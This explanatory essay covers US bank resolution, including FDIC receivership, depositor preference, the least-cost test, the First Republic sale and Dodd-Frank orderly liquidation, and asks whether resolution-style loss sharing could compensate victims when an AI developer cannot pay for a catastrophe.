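# Bank resolution regimes that impose losses on shareholders while protecting depositors, and their use for AI harm

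## How a failing bank's losses are shared out, and why the idea is raised for AI

In bank resolution, a public authority handles a failing bank under special law instead of ordinary bankruptcy. The authority takes control of the bank, ensures that protected depositors get their money, and usually removes the senior managers. Shareholders bear the losses first, followed by lenders. In the United States, the authority is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits.

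The same combination could be useful after a large accident involving an AI system, when injured people need money that the developer may not have. No legislature appears to have enacted a resolution procedure for that purpose. So far there is only ordinary liability law and some published proposals for state-backed cover. The analogy with banking is useful only to the extent that the two cases are similar.

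### A loss of 15 on a balance sheet of 100

A bank's balance sheet lists what the bank owns, mostly loans and securities, and the claims of the people who funded it. Suppose a bank has assets of 100. Customers have deposited 80, of which 60 is insured and 20 is not. These deposits are debts, because the bank owes customers their account balances. Investors have lent the bank another 12 by buying its bonds. The 8 left after subtracting all debts is equity, the shareholders' stake. In the United States, the FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per ownership category (Carpenter and Contino, 2023, *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures*).

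Now some of the loans go bad and the assets fall to 85. The bank still owes 92. The first 8 of the loss wipes out the equity, and the other 7 falls on the bondholders, who get back 5 of their 12. Depositors lose nothing. If the assets fall further, to 72, the bondholders lose everything and the loss reaches the deposits.

| Claim | Amount at the start | Received if assets fall to 85 | Received if assets fall to 72 |
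|---|---|---|---|
| Insured deposits | 60 | 60 | 60 (54 from the bank's assets, 6 from the insurer) |
| Uninsured deposits | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Bonds | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Equity | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern comes from the creditor ranking, the legal order in which a failed firm's creditors are repaid from its estate, which is everything of value it has left. In a US bank failure, secured creditors come first. Each has a claim on a particular asset, the collateral, and can collect up to that asset's value, while an unsecured creditor has only the firm's promise to pay. Next come the costs of running the receivership (which the example ignores), then deposits, then other general debts, then debts whose holders agreed to be repaid after the other creditors. Shareholders come last.

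Small changes in the ranking of claims can greatly change who bears the losses. If 5 of the 12 in bonds had been secured, then with assets at 85 those bondholders would collect in full, the depositors would take the remaining 80, and the unsecured bondholders would get nothing. If deposits had no priority over bonds, which was the federal rule until Congress passed the Depositor Preference Act in 1993, depositors and bondholders would all receive about 92 cents on the dollar. Depositors would then bear about 6 of the 7 in losses that bondholders bear in the table. Even the 5 that bondholders recover in the table may be too high. Bliss and Kaufman (2006), in *U.S. Corporate and Bank Insolvency Regimes*, observed that general creditors of failed US banks had rarely recovered anything in the preceding years, though those banks were mostly small.

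When the FDIC pays an insured depositor, it takes over that depositor's claim on the failed bank's estate (subrogation). In the last column, it pays out 60 and collects 54. The table follows Bliss and Kaufman, who describe the FDIC and the uninsured depositors as sharing equally in what the estate yields. Carpenter and Contino list insured deposits a line above uninsured ones. If that order means insured deposits are paid first, the uninsured depositors would bear the whole loss of 8.

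Deposit insurance calms customers, but it also takes away their reason to care what the bank does with their money. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. Shareholders are prone to it too, especially when little of their stake is left. Suppose the same bank's assets fall to 93, leaving equity of 1, and its managers are offered a bet that is equally likely to add 10 to the assets or destroy 14. The bet loses 2 on average, but it still appeals to shareholders because their stake either rises from 1 to 11 or falls to nothing. If the bet fails, the bondholders lose all 12, and the depositors and their insurer lose 1. Bliss and Kaufman call this gambling for resurrection and list preventing it as one of the benefits of closing a weak bank early.

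### Why a bank cannot wait for a bankruptcy court

An ordinary company in financial trouble can use the courts to get time to reorganise. Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a stay stops creditors from collecting, the existing managers usually keep running the company, and for at least 120 days only the company may propose a reorganisation plan. Creditors then vote on the plan by class. United Airlines kept flying while it went through this process from 2002 to 2006, which cost more than $300 million in legal and consulting fees.

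A bank can't suspend its debts and keep operating, as some other insolvent companies can. An introductory chapter on bank insolvency, *Part I Elements of Bank Resolution Regimes, 1 Introduction*, attributes the difference to what banks owe. An insolvent manufacturer can stop paying its lenders while it continues to pay its suppliers, and the lenders often recover more as a result. Nearly everything a bank owes is financial, so suspending its financial debts means locking its customers' accounts, including the ones they use to pay wages and rent. Customers who expect this will try to withdraw their money first. With the example bank's assets at 72, an uninsured depositor who withdraws before closure gets 100 cents on the dollar, while one who waits gets at most 90. It is therefore sensible for each depositor to withdraw, but the resulting run is ruinous for the bank, which has to sell assets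 in a hurry to pay them. Banks also process payments and lend to one another, so the damage spreads.

The FDIC handles bank failures administratively and does not need a court's permission to act. It can sell a bank over a weekend, and insured depositors usually have their money at once. Other creditors wait longer. Bliss and Kaufman counted 24 US bank failures between 2000 and 2005, and 19 of these cases were apparently still open after 6 to 50 months. In those 19 cases, the first payment to uninsured claimants came after 4.4 months on average and covered 54 percent of the claim.

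Another argument for resolution regimes concerns incentives. Bankruptcy is not a credible threat if it would do too much damage to use, according to VoxEU, an economic policy site. If the government's only alternative is to put in public money, bankers and their lenders will come to count on that money.

Lawmakers have built three main forms of resolution in response:

- In an FDIC receivership, the FDIC takes over a failed US bank, pays the insured depositors and sells or winds up the rest, normally by whichever method costs its insurance fund least.
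- The orderly liquidation authority, in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, allows the US government to put a large financial company into a similar FDIC receivership.
- In a bail-in, the authority writes off the shares and writes off debt or converts it into new shares, so that investors cover the loss while the bank stays open.

European authorities can choose between bailing in a failing bank and transferring its business to a buyer or a temporary bridge bank, according to Banque de France's *Loss absorption for the resolution of banking crises*. In Europe, as in the United States, an administrative body runs the procedure instead of a judge.

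### When an AI developer cannot pay

Unlike depositors, many of the people an AI system might injure will never have dealt with the developer, and become its creditors only through their injury. If the damages exceed what the developer owns, it is judgment-proof, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) defines as lacking the assets to compensate victims in full. As Friedman (2025) explains in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, victims are then undercompensated, and the developer has too little reason to prevent losses beyond what it can pay. Like the nearly failed bank, the developer stands to keep the gains from a risk while others bear the losses it can't cover, though here those others are the public rather than bondholders.

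Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, registered its shares for public sale in October (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), and its accounts give a rough measure of how much harm a developer could pay for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads them as showing $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Friedman's benchmarks are Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, estimated at $16 trillion for the United States. Anthropic's cash would just cover the first and less than 1 percent of the second. The comparison is crude. The company could also sell assets or raise capital, though this would be harder in the weeks after a disaster, and its suppliers would be claiming the same money as the victims. Developers with less cash would run out after much less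 harm.

Private insurance fills only part of the gap. A legal duty to insure makes a developer pay for expected losses in advance, through premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that insurance must be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm gains nothing by insuring liabilities it would never have to pay. But Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of a possible catastrophe beyond insurers' capacity, and that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from their policies.

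Public reinsurance is a state promise to cover AI losses above what the developer and private insurers can pay. The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues describe it as having three layers, in which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest. They suggest a comparable structure for AI catastrophes and point out that a government that commits itself beforehand can ask for security requirements, disclosure or premiums in return. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) had earlier proposed compulsory government cover for developers of the largest models, with fees that rise with the estimated risk. The terms of such cover matter, since Trout and colleagues also cite evidence that the US terrorism insurance programme, which they class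 as a straight subsidy, has produced moral hazard.

### The breached condition

Safety conditions raise a difficulty that premiums do not. Someone has to decide what happens when a developer breaks them and people get hurt.

In a made-up case, a developer is worth 50 after its other debts. Under the scheme, private insurers pay the first 5 of any loss, the developer pays the next 15, and the state pays everything above 20. An AI system then causes harm of 100, and investigators find that the developer had skipped the safety tests on which its cover depended. If the state pays anyway, it spends 80, the victims recover in full, and the developer's owners keep 35. If the state refuses, the developer owes 95 but can pay only 50. The owners then lose everything, and the victims, who had no part in the breach, are left 45 short.

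The scheme could avoid the first result by making the developer use up all its own money before any public money is paid. Friedman considers such a rule, an exhaustion threshold, for a related plan in which the other AI firms would cover the excess. He thinks it is probably the cleanest protection against moral hazard. But he doubts that it suits AI, because the failing firm might be the one best placed to prevent further harm, and its staff and technology could pass to less careful owners. The threshold also would not make withholding public money a more useful sanction, because once the developer has nothing left, withholding it would badly hurt the victims without affecting the owners.

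A government also probably would not carry out a threat to deny relief to the victims of a major disaster. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly commit to doing so, and developers can foresee this. Yet critics of state-backed compensation fear that the state will pay without any consequence for the developer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that such schemes may leave the public bearing the losses while private companies keep the profits, and asks how a state could limit moral hazard and still compensate victims adequately.

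Bank resolution is one answer, because an insured depositor's right to payment does not depend on how well the managers behaved. The FDIC pays the depositor, takes over the claim, and deals with the owners and managers separately. If the made-up case were handled this way, the victims would receive their 100 straight away, the authority would take the developer's whole 50, and the state would be left with a bill of 45 instead of 80.

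The owners in that case lose everything because the developer, once it has forfeited its cover, owes more than it is worth. Bank shareholders lose everything for the same reason, even if the bank was careful and failed through bad luck, so the loss is not a fine. US regulators may close a bank before it is insolvent. Shareholders then lose control, but Bliss and Kaufman note that they keep their claim to any value left after creditors are paid. If the bank in the first example had closed with assets of 96, its creditors would have received 92 and its shareholders 4, less costs, even if its managers had been reckless.

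The analogy weakens when the harm is smaller. If the AI system had caused harm of 40, the insurers would pay 5, the breaching developer would pay 35, and the developer's owners would still hold 15. Bank resolution has no rule for taking that 15 from them. Taking it would be a penalty and would need separate legal authority.

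## Closing a failed bank: FDIC receivership step by step

The authority that chartered a US bank, either a federal agency or a state regulator, usually decides when to close it and then appoints the FDIC as receiver. The bank's managers and creditors cannot declare it insolvent, as Carpenter and Contino point out, and regulators can seize it without notice or a hearing.

### Finding a buyer in secret

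Regulators may appoint a receiver when a bank's assets no longer cover its debts. They may also act earlier, if the bank has too little capital and no reasonable prospect of raising more, and on a few grounds unrelated to solvency, such as a money-laundering conviction. Once a bank is "critically undercapitalized", they generally have 90 days to close it, according to the FDIC's *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships* (2017), a chapter of the agency's history of the 2008–2013 crisis. If a state regulator can't or won't close a failing bank, the FDIC can, though it used that power only once during the crisis.

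The law also allows the FDIC to run a weak bank as conservator to try to make it financially sound again. This hardly ever happens. Carpenter and Contino cite a count of two banks resolved in conservatorship between 1934 and 2005.

The FDIC starts looking for a buyer before the public knows that the bank is failing, because a rumour could start a run. *“Least-Cost” Resolution* (Kress, 2026) describes the process. The agency lists banks that have satisfactory ratings from their supervisors and are big enough to absorb the failing one. A bidder should have more than twice the failing bank's assets if it is in the same state, four times if it is in a neighbouring state and five times if it is further away. The FDIC applies these limits loosely. In 492 auctions between 2007 and 2013, about a quarter of the winners did not strictly meet them. Other regulators can object to names on the list. The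 remaining banks sign a confidentiality agreement and inspect the failing bank's records in an online data room.

Each bidder states whether it wants all or part of the bank and names two prices. The asset discount is the money it wants from the FDIC for taking on the bank's loans and securities, which are usually worth less than their stated value. The deposit premium is what it will pay for the deposits, which bring customers. The discount is usually larger than the premium, so the FDIC normally pays the buyer.

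The FDIC may also invite bidders to propose loss sharing, in which the FDIC covers part of any later losses on the failed bank's loans. In a standard agreement, the FDIC bears 80 percent of the losses up to a threshold and 95 percent beyond it. Bidders can also offer the FDIC the right to buy shares in the bidding bank, which tend to rise in price when such a deal is announced. Because bidders don't know exactly how the FDIC will score these terms, they often submit several bids for the same failed bank.

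Some of this preparation is wasted, because a weak bank occasionally survives. In other cases the FDIC has almost no time to prepare, usually because of fraud or because the bank has run out of cash.

### Closing day

On closing day, the bank loses its charter and shuts, and the FDIC becomes receiver of the entire business. If the FDIC has found a buyer, it then transfers the agreed assets and debts to that buyer. Regulators typically close the bank on a Friday so that its offices can reopen on Monday as part of the buyer. Depositors whose accounts move automatically become the buyer's customers.

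Whatever the buyer does not take stays in the receivership. The FDIC now holds all the powers of the failed bank's shareholders, directors and officers, so it can sell the business without a shareholder vote. It can cancel the bank's contracts, and the other party can then claim only its direct losses. It can also recover money the bank transferred to cheat creditors.

Another power protects the FDIC from secret side deals. A borrower who says a loan officer promised never to collect the debt can rely on that promise against the FDIC only if it was put in writing at the time of the loan, approved by the bank's board or loan committee, and kept continuously in the bank's records. According to Carpenter and Contino, courts have extended the rule to innocent unwritten understandings, so it can hurt honest borrowers. No other agency may direct the FDIC as receiver, and courts generally cannot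 stop it from using its powers.

### The FDIC as insurer and as receiver

The FDIC has two separate roles in a bank failure, each with its own funds. As insurer, it runs the Deposit Insurance Fund and must pay insured depositors as soon as possible. As receiver, it manages the failed bank's estate, sells the assets and pays creditors from the proceeds.

Banks pay for the fund through regular premiums. Kress puts these at 0.025 to 0.42 percent of a bank's liabilities a year, depending on its size, complexity and supervisory rating. The fund held $137 billion at the end of 2024. If it runs short, the FDIC can borrow up to $100 billion from the Treasury, but must repay the loan with interest from later premiums.

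As insurer, the FDIC takes over insured depositors' claims through subrogation, which often makes it the largest creditor of the estate it manages as receiver. It therefore has its own stake in how much the estate pays and to whom. The main protection for other creditors is that the FDIC cannot choose the order of payment. Congress set that order in the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, at 12 U.S.C. 1821(d)(11): the receiver's expenses come first, then deposits, then all other unsecured debts, and finally shareholders. If a secured creditor's collateral is worth less than the debt, the shortfall becomes an unsecured claim.

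The priority for deposits is called depositor preference. Insured and uninsured deposits rank equally, although Carpenter and Contino list them separately. The FDIC therefore recovers the same share of its claim as uninsured depositors do.

Suppose the example bank's assets have now fallen from 100 to 70. Ignoring the receiver's expenses, the estate can pay 87.5 percent of the 80 in deposits and nothing to anyone who ranks below depositors.

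| Claim | Amount | Paid by the estate | Loss | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured deposits | 60 | 52.5 | 7.5 | The FDIC's fund |
| Uninsured deposits | 20 | 17.5 | 2.5 | The depositors |
| Bonds | 12 | 0 | 12 | The bondholders |
| Equity | 8 | 0 | 8 | The shareholders |

Depositor preference protects the fund as well as depositors. Without it, the bondholders would share the 70 with the depositors, and both groups would recover about 76 percent of their claims. The fund's loss would rise from 7.5 to about 14.

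### Claims and dividends

Creditors other than insured depositors have to go through a claims process. The FDIC notifies them of the deadline for filing a claim, which must be at least 90 days away. The FDIC has 180 days after receiving a claim to accept or reject it, and may reject any claim that the creditor has not proved to its satisfaction. The creditor then has 60 days to ask for an administrative review or go to court. If the creditor does neither, the rejection is final. People who were already suing the bank when it failed also have to file a claim.

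A creditor who files on the last day of a 90-day window may not get a first decision until nine months after the notice, and a court case would add to that time.

The receiver pays accepted claims in instalments, called dividends, as it sells the assets. These are unrelated to the dividends a healthy company pays its shareholders. Suppose the receiver of the example bank sells assets for 40 in the first few months and for another 30 over the next two years. The first dividend is 50 cents on the dollar, so the FDIC as insurer receives 30 and the uninsured depositors receive 10. Later dividends pay the FDIC another 22.5 and the uninsured depositors another 7.5. An uninsured depositor with a payroll to meet may care more about the delay than about the eventual loss of 12.5 percent.

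The receiver has some control over the delay because it decides how fast to sell. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the FDIC kept and managed many failed banks' assets itself, which proved costly. Investors held back because they expected the eventual sale of so many assets to push prices down. Borrowers also pressed the agency for easier terms. The FDIC concluded that it should sell assets at closure or soon after, for whatever price it could get.

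The receivership lasts until the FDIC has disposed of all the assets and dealt with all the claims, including any it brings against the bank's former officers. To finish sooner, the FDIC can buy any small remaining assets itself.

### Sale, bridge bank or payoff

Insured depositors are safe whichever method the FDIC chooses. Uninsured depositors either recover everything almost at once or wait for dividends, depending on the method.

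| Method | Insured depositors | Uninsured depositors |
|---|---|---|
| Sale with all deposits | Have an account at the buyer, usually by the next business day | The same, in full |
| Sale with insured deposits only | Have an account at the buyer, usually by the next business day | Receive dividends from the estate |
| Bridge bank | Keep access to their money at the temporary bank | Keep access if the FDIC transfers their deposits, otherwise receive dividends |
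| Deposit payoff | Receive a cheque from the FDIC or an account at another bank | Receive dividends from the estate |

The FDIC usually sells the failed bank through a purchase and assumption, so called because the buyer purchases assets and assumes deposits. A sale typically costs the FDIC the least, because a working bank with loyal customers is worth more than its loans alone. If nobody makes an acceptable offer, the FDIC pays off the insured deposits and liquidates the bank.

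If the FDIC needs more time to find a permanent solution for a failed bank, it can charter a new national bank, called a bridge bank, and move the failed bank's business into it. The FDIC can run the bridge bank for two years, with up to three one-year extensions. It needed one in July 2008, when regulators closed the California mortgage lender IndyMac too suddenly for the FDIC to find a buyer. IndyMac's failure cost the deposit insurance fund more than $12 billion, making it the most expensive in the FDIC's history at the time. The FDIC also used bridge banks for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in March 2023, when the government invoked the systemic risk exception to protect their uninsured depositors.

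The FDIC can in principle keep a troubled bank open by lending to it or buying assets from it. This is much better for shareholders, who may keep a reduced stake. The FDIC used this method widely in the 1980s but largely gave it up after Congress tightened the rules in 1991. Since 2010 it has been unable to use the systemic risk exception to keep a failing bank open.

### The least-cost test

The least-cost test limits the FDIC's choice among these methods. The FDIC may act only when necessary to protect insured deposits, and it must use the method that costs the Deposit Insurance Fund the least. For each bid, it estimates what the fund would pay and later recover, discounts future amounts to their present value, and counts any federal tax revenue the government would lose through the deal. It then compares the cheapest bid with the cost of liquidation, which is the insured deposits minus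 expected recoveries from the bank's assets.

Liquidating the example bank would cost the fund 60 minus 52.5, or 7.5. Suppose two banks make offers. Valley Bank would take only the insured deposits and pay a premium of 2, which would raise the estate from 70 to 72. Harbor Bank would take all the assets and all the deposits if the FDIC paid it 5. It would receive 75 in assets and cash and take on 80 in deposits, so it would in effect be paying 5 for the customers.

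| Method | Cost to the fund | Uninsured depositors receive |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit payoff | 7.5 | 17.5 of 20 |
| Sale of insured deposits to Valley Bank | 6 | 18 of 20 |
| Sale of the whole bank to Harbor Bank | 5 | 20 of 20 |

The FDIC has to accept Harbor Bank's offer. The uninsured depositors recover everything only because the cheapest offer happens to include them. If Harbor Bank had asked for 6.5, the FDIC would have had to sell to Valley Bank to save 0.5, even though the uninsured depositors would then have lost 2.

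Before 1991 it could have, because a rescue then only had to cost less than liquidation. Harbor Bank's offer would have been acceptable at any price below 7.5. Between 1985 and 1990, the authorities fully protected more than 99 percent of uninsured deposits in failed banks. During the savings and loan crisis of those years, failures of banks and savings institutions cost close to $200 billion, more than $130 billion of it from taxpayers. According to Kress, Congress then imposed the least-cost test to stop avoidable losses to the fund, whose balance had halved to $9 billion between 1987 and 1990, and to give uninsured depositors a reason to avoid risky banks.

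Outsiders can do little to check the FDIC's calculations. Courts cannot review its choice. Congress at first required an annual outside audit of how well the agency followed the test, but repealed that requirement in 1996.

### First Republic and JPMorgan

California's regulator closed First Republic Bank on May 1, 2023, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same day. The bank had $229 billion in assets, and its failure was the second-largest in US history. The authorities did not invoke the systemic risk exception, so the least-cost test applied.

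JPMorgan, PNC, Fifth Third and Citizens bid for First Republic. JPMorgan was about four times the size of the other three combined. Federal law normally forbids a merger that would leave one bank with more than 10 percent of US deposits, and JPMorgan already held more than 12 percent. It was allowed to bid under an exception because First Republic had failed.

JPMorgan took all the deposits, including the uninsured ones, and nearly all the assets. In return, the FDIC agreed to share losses on some of the loans and lent JPMorgan $50 billion. The agency estimated the cost to its fund at about $13 billion, less than the cost of liquidation. It does not publish cost estimates for losing bids. According to a letter from Senators JD Vance and Elizabeth Warren, people who claimed to know about the auction told Vance's office that the next most viable bid was probably closer to $1 billion worse.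 Press reports suggested this bid came from PNC.

The FDIC later raised its estimate of the cost by $3.7 billion, to $16.7 billion. The increase is several times the reported gap between the two leading bids, and Kress argues that errors of this size can easily distort comparisons between bids. They can, but the revision doesn't show that the FDIC picked the wrong bid. If First Republic's loans were worth less than the agency had thought, an offer from PNC with similar loss sharing would also have turned out more expensive. The ranking would change only if the error affected the two bids differently, and the FDIC has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether it did.

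### Should the FDIC be free to pay more?

Kress wants Congress to repeal the least-cost test, partly because he thinks it gives the largest banks an advantage. Investors expect the government to rescue a bank like JPMorgan, so they lend to it at interest rates an estimated 0.2 to 1 percentage point lower, which lets it bid more. Local rivals also have a reason to bid high, because they can pay savers less once a competitor is gone. The test requires the FDIC to ignore such effects even when the difference in cost is small. Kress thinks a sale to PNC would have created a stronger challenger to the four biggest US banks without adding to the risks already concentrated in JPMorgan.

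Michael Hsu, who was JPMorgan's main federal regulator and sat on the FDIC's board, told Congress that he would have feared more financial instability that weekend if another bank had bought First Republic. But the FDIC could not weigh that argument under the test either.

The case for the test is that it limits the fund's losses. Kress himself cites research by the law professor Michael Ohlrogge, who found that the test held down costs very effectively for its first fifteen years. From 1992 to 2007, resolving a failed bank cost the fund an average of 10 percent of the bank's assets. The average rose to 18.2 percent from 2008 onwards, when, in Ohlrogge's view, the FDIC no longer followed the test closely. Those were also years of financial crisis, so looser discipline can't explain the whole rise.

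Kress replies that banks, not taxpayers, pay into the fund. This is true in ordinary years, but he accepts that banks probably pass some of the cost on to customers and that taxpayers may have to cover extreme losses, as they did in the savings and loan crisis. A fixed rule also makes it harder for a favoured bidder to lobby for a cheap sale. His evidence on competition seems to support a narrow exception better than repeal. In a study of 318 failures between 2007 and 2010, only 13 auctions raised local concentration by more than the Justice Department's merger guidelines allowed.

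Congress has been considering an exception of that kind. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Least Cost Exception Act* (2026), H.R. 6547, has sponsors from both parties. According to the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Least Cost Exception Act*, the House Financial Services Committee approved it 50 to 0 in December 2025. The committee sent it to the full House in February 2026.

A least-cost exception is also section 701 of a much larger banking bill, H.R. 6955. In the committee's April version of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026), the FDIC could turn down the cheapest offer in order to keep a failed bank out of the hands of a global systemically important bank, one whose failure could damage the whole financial system. Several conditions would apply:

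- The FDIC and the Federal Reserve, after consulting the Treasury, would have to find that the benefit of limiting concentration outweighs the added risk to the fund.
- The FDIC would have to choose the cheapest option that does not involve such a bank, and that option could not cost more than liquidation.
- The extra cost could not exceed a limit set under FDIC rules.
- The buyer would have to make payments to the FDIC over at least five years, in an amount that takes the extra cost into account.

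If the rule had applied to First Republic and the gap really was $1 billion, the FDIC could have sold the bank to PNC and collected about $200 million a year from PNC for five years. The fund might have lost little in the end. But PNC would have gained only more time to pay, so the exception would do little for smaller banks that can't match a giant bank's price even in instalments.

Section 703 of the same bill, which would narrow the exception that allowed JPMorgan to exceed the 10 percent limit, might have mattered more. A bank over the limit could buy a failed one only if regulators had clear and convincing evidence that the sale was necessary to prevent serious economic or financial harm, and only if no qualified bidder under the limit had come forward. If PNC's bid had met the bill's capital and management standards, JPMorgan could not have bought First Republic, no matter how much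 less its offer would have cost the fund. The bill does not cap the extra cost to the fund in that situation.

Both sections were still in the House Rules Committee's print of H.R. 6955. The House passed the bill 270 to 155 on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee (Ripon Advance, *House advances Barr and Hill's Main Street Capital Access Act to Senate*, 2026). It needs 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democratic support (Williams, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*, 2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in January 2027.

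## Winding up a large financial group under the Dodd-Frank Act

An FDIC bank receivership covers only the bank. The largest US banks belong to groups in which a parent holding company owns the bank, a securities broker and many other businesses at home and abroad. Before 2010, the FDIC had no power over the parent or those other businesses. If a group failed, the parent would go to a bankruptcy court, the broker into a special procedure for brokers, any insurance company to its state regulator, and the foreign businesses to foreign authorities. Foreign supervisors could refuse to release local assets. The businesses also shared staff, computer systems and funding, so closing one could stop the others from operating.

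The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 exposed another weakness in US bankruptcy. The stay that stops creditors from collecting does not apply to derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a currency or a bond. According to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e)* (2025), Lehman's trading partners could therefore end their contracts immediately and sell the collateral, which destroyed value and spread the damage.

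Congress responded with the orderly liquidation authority in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act. The government can use it on a large financial company, such as a bank's parent, if an ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. Bankruptcy remains the normal procedure, and Title II does not cover insured banks themselves. Under the U.S. Code, a company that is neither a bank holding company nor supervised by the Federal Reserve qualifies only if at least 85 percent of its revenue comes from financial activities, so an AI developer would not qualify.

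### The three keys

Three authorities must agree to use Title II, so officials call the decision the "three keys" process. The Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC's board must each recommend its use by a vote of two-thirds of their serving members. The Treasury Secretary then decides, after consulting the President. The Securities and Exchange Commission takes the FDIC's place if the group's largest US subsidiary is a broker, and the director of the Federal Insurance Office does if it is an insurer.

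The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* requires the Secretary to make seven findings:

- The company is in default or in danger of default.
- Its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm US financial stability.
- No viable private alternative would prevent the default.
- The effects on creditors, shareholders and others are appropriate, given the effect on financial stability.
- The planned action would avoid or reduce the harm, taking into account the cost to the Treasury and any encouragement to take excessive risks.
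- A regulator has ordered the company to convert any convertible debt that is subject to such an order.
- The company meets the legal definition of a financial company.

Officials can act before the company is insolvent. It counts as in danger of default if, for example, it is likely to lose nearly all its capital, with no reasonable prospect of avoiding this, or is likely to be unable to pay its debts on time.

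If the company's directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC at once. Shareholders and creditors cannot sue the directors for consenting in good faith. If the directors refuse, the Secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The company can oppose it at a confidential hearing. The judge may review only the Secretary's findings that the company is a financial company and that it is in default or in danger of default, and can reject either finding only if it is arbitrary and capricious.

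If the judge does not rule within 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically. If the judge rejects it, the Secretary can amend it and file again immediately. The company has 30 days to appeal, but an appeal does not suspend the receivership. Anyone who recklessly reveals the case faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

No judge therefore reviews the finding that bankruptcy would harm financial stability, which is the main reason for using Title II. A judge could hardly assess that in a day, and a public hearing could start a run. But the owners can lose their company without any court considering whether the emergency was real. Congress instead required the Secretary to explain the decision to congressional leaders within 24 hours of the appointment, the FDIC to publish a report within 60 days, and the Comptroller General to review the decision.

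### Only the parent enters receivership

For the eight largest and most complex US banking groups, the FDIC prefers a method called single point of entry, which it developed in 2013. Only the parent company enters receivership, while the subsidiaries stay open, including the bank that holds customers' deposits. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) sets out the steps.

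Suppose a parent company owns all the shares of one bank. The bank has assets of 100 and owes 84 to depositors and other outsiders and 6 to the parent, which leaves equity of 10. The parent's assets are this equity, its loan of 6 to the bank and cash of 4, or 20 in total. It owes bondholders 11, so its shareholders' stake is 9.

The bank then loses 12. Its assets fall to 88, which is less than the 90 it owes, so the parent's shares in it are worthless. The parent can expect only 4 back on its loan to the bank. That and its cash come to 8, which is less than the 11 it owes bondholders, so the parent is insolvent too.

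The FDIC takes control of the parent and sets up a bridge company, a temporary firm that will own the bank. It moves the parent's assets to the bridge company and leaves the bonds and shares in the receivership. The bridge company cancels the 6 that the bank owes it and puts 3 of its own cash into the bank.

| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the transfer to the bridge company |
|---|---|---|---|
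| Bank's assets | 100 | 88 | 91 |
| Bank's debts to outsiders | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Bank's debt to the company that owns it | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Bank's equity | 10 | -2 | 7 |
| Cash held by the company that owns the bank | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Bonds owed by the company that owns the bank | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The bank has equity again, and its customers have lost nothing. The bridge company does not take on the parent's bonds and is worth 8, made up of the bank's equity of 7 and cash of 1.

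That 8 belongs to the people left in the receivership. The FDIC could sell the bridge company and give them the money, but it doubts that investors or other banks could absorb such a large company quickly, so it plans a securities-for-claims exchange. The successor to the bridge company might issue new bonds worth 3 and shares worth 5, and give them all to the old bondholders. The bondholders would then own the company and hold securities worth 8 in place of claims of 11. The old shareholders would receive nothing. Some foreign authorities would instead convert the debt into shares without first closing the original company.

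Under this method, creditors' protection depends on which company owes them money. Depositors have claims on the bank, which stays open, while bondholders have claims on the parent, which is wound up. Someone who had won unsecured damages against the parent would normally be left with a claim on the parent, like the bondholders.

The parent also needs enough resources. In the example, a loss of 20 would wipe out the shareholders and bondholders and still leave the bank with no equity. The FDIC would then have to put the bank into ordinary bank receivership, in which uninsured depositors could lose money. The financial policy consultancy Federal Financial Analytics (FedFin, 2024) criticised the FDIC for not considering whether uninsured depositors could tell which banks would stay open. If they couldn't, they might withdraw their money anyway.

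### The expected timetable

As with an ordinary bank, the FDIC would prefer to take over on a Friday, which would give it the weekend to set up the bridge company. It would appoint a new board and chief executive from a list of candidates it keeps ready. They would run the business day to day, while the FDIC kept control of major decisions such as sales of subsidiaries and borrowing plans.

| Time | Step |
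|---|---|
| Friday evening | The FDIC becomes receiver and creates the bridge company |
| Monday morning | The subsidiaries open for business |
| Following week | The FDIC publishes a notice asking creditors to file claims |
| 90 days after the notice | Deadline for claims |
| Up to 180 days after a claim arrives | The FDIC accepts or rejects it |
| At least nine months after the takeover | Creditors receive their new securities and the bridge company's temporary status ends |
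| Two years, or up to five with extensions | Legal limit on the life of the bridge company |
| Three years, or up to five with extensions | Legal limit on the receivership, unless lawsuits are still pending |

The periods for filing and deciding claims could take up the full nine months, and the FDIC also needs audited accounts and two independent opinions on what the business is worth in that time. It hopes to save time by accepting some claims based on the company's records and by dealing with trustees who represent groups of bondholders. FedFin objected that the FDIC had left open several options for handling claims, with very different consequences for creditors.

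### Terms the FDIC cannot waive

The FDIC has wide discretion over the business, but much less over who bears the losses. The U.S. Code's *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions* requires it to:

- act for the sake of US financial stability and not to preserve the company
- pay shareholders nothing until it has fully paid all other claims and any public loans
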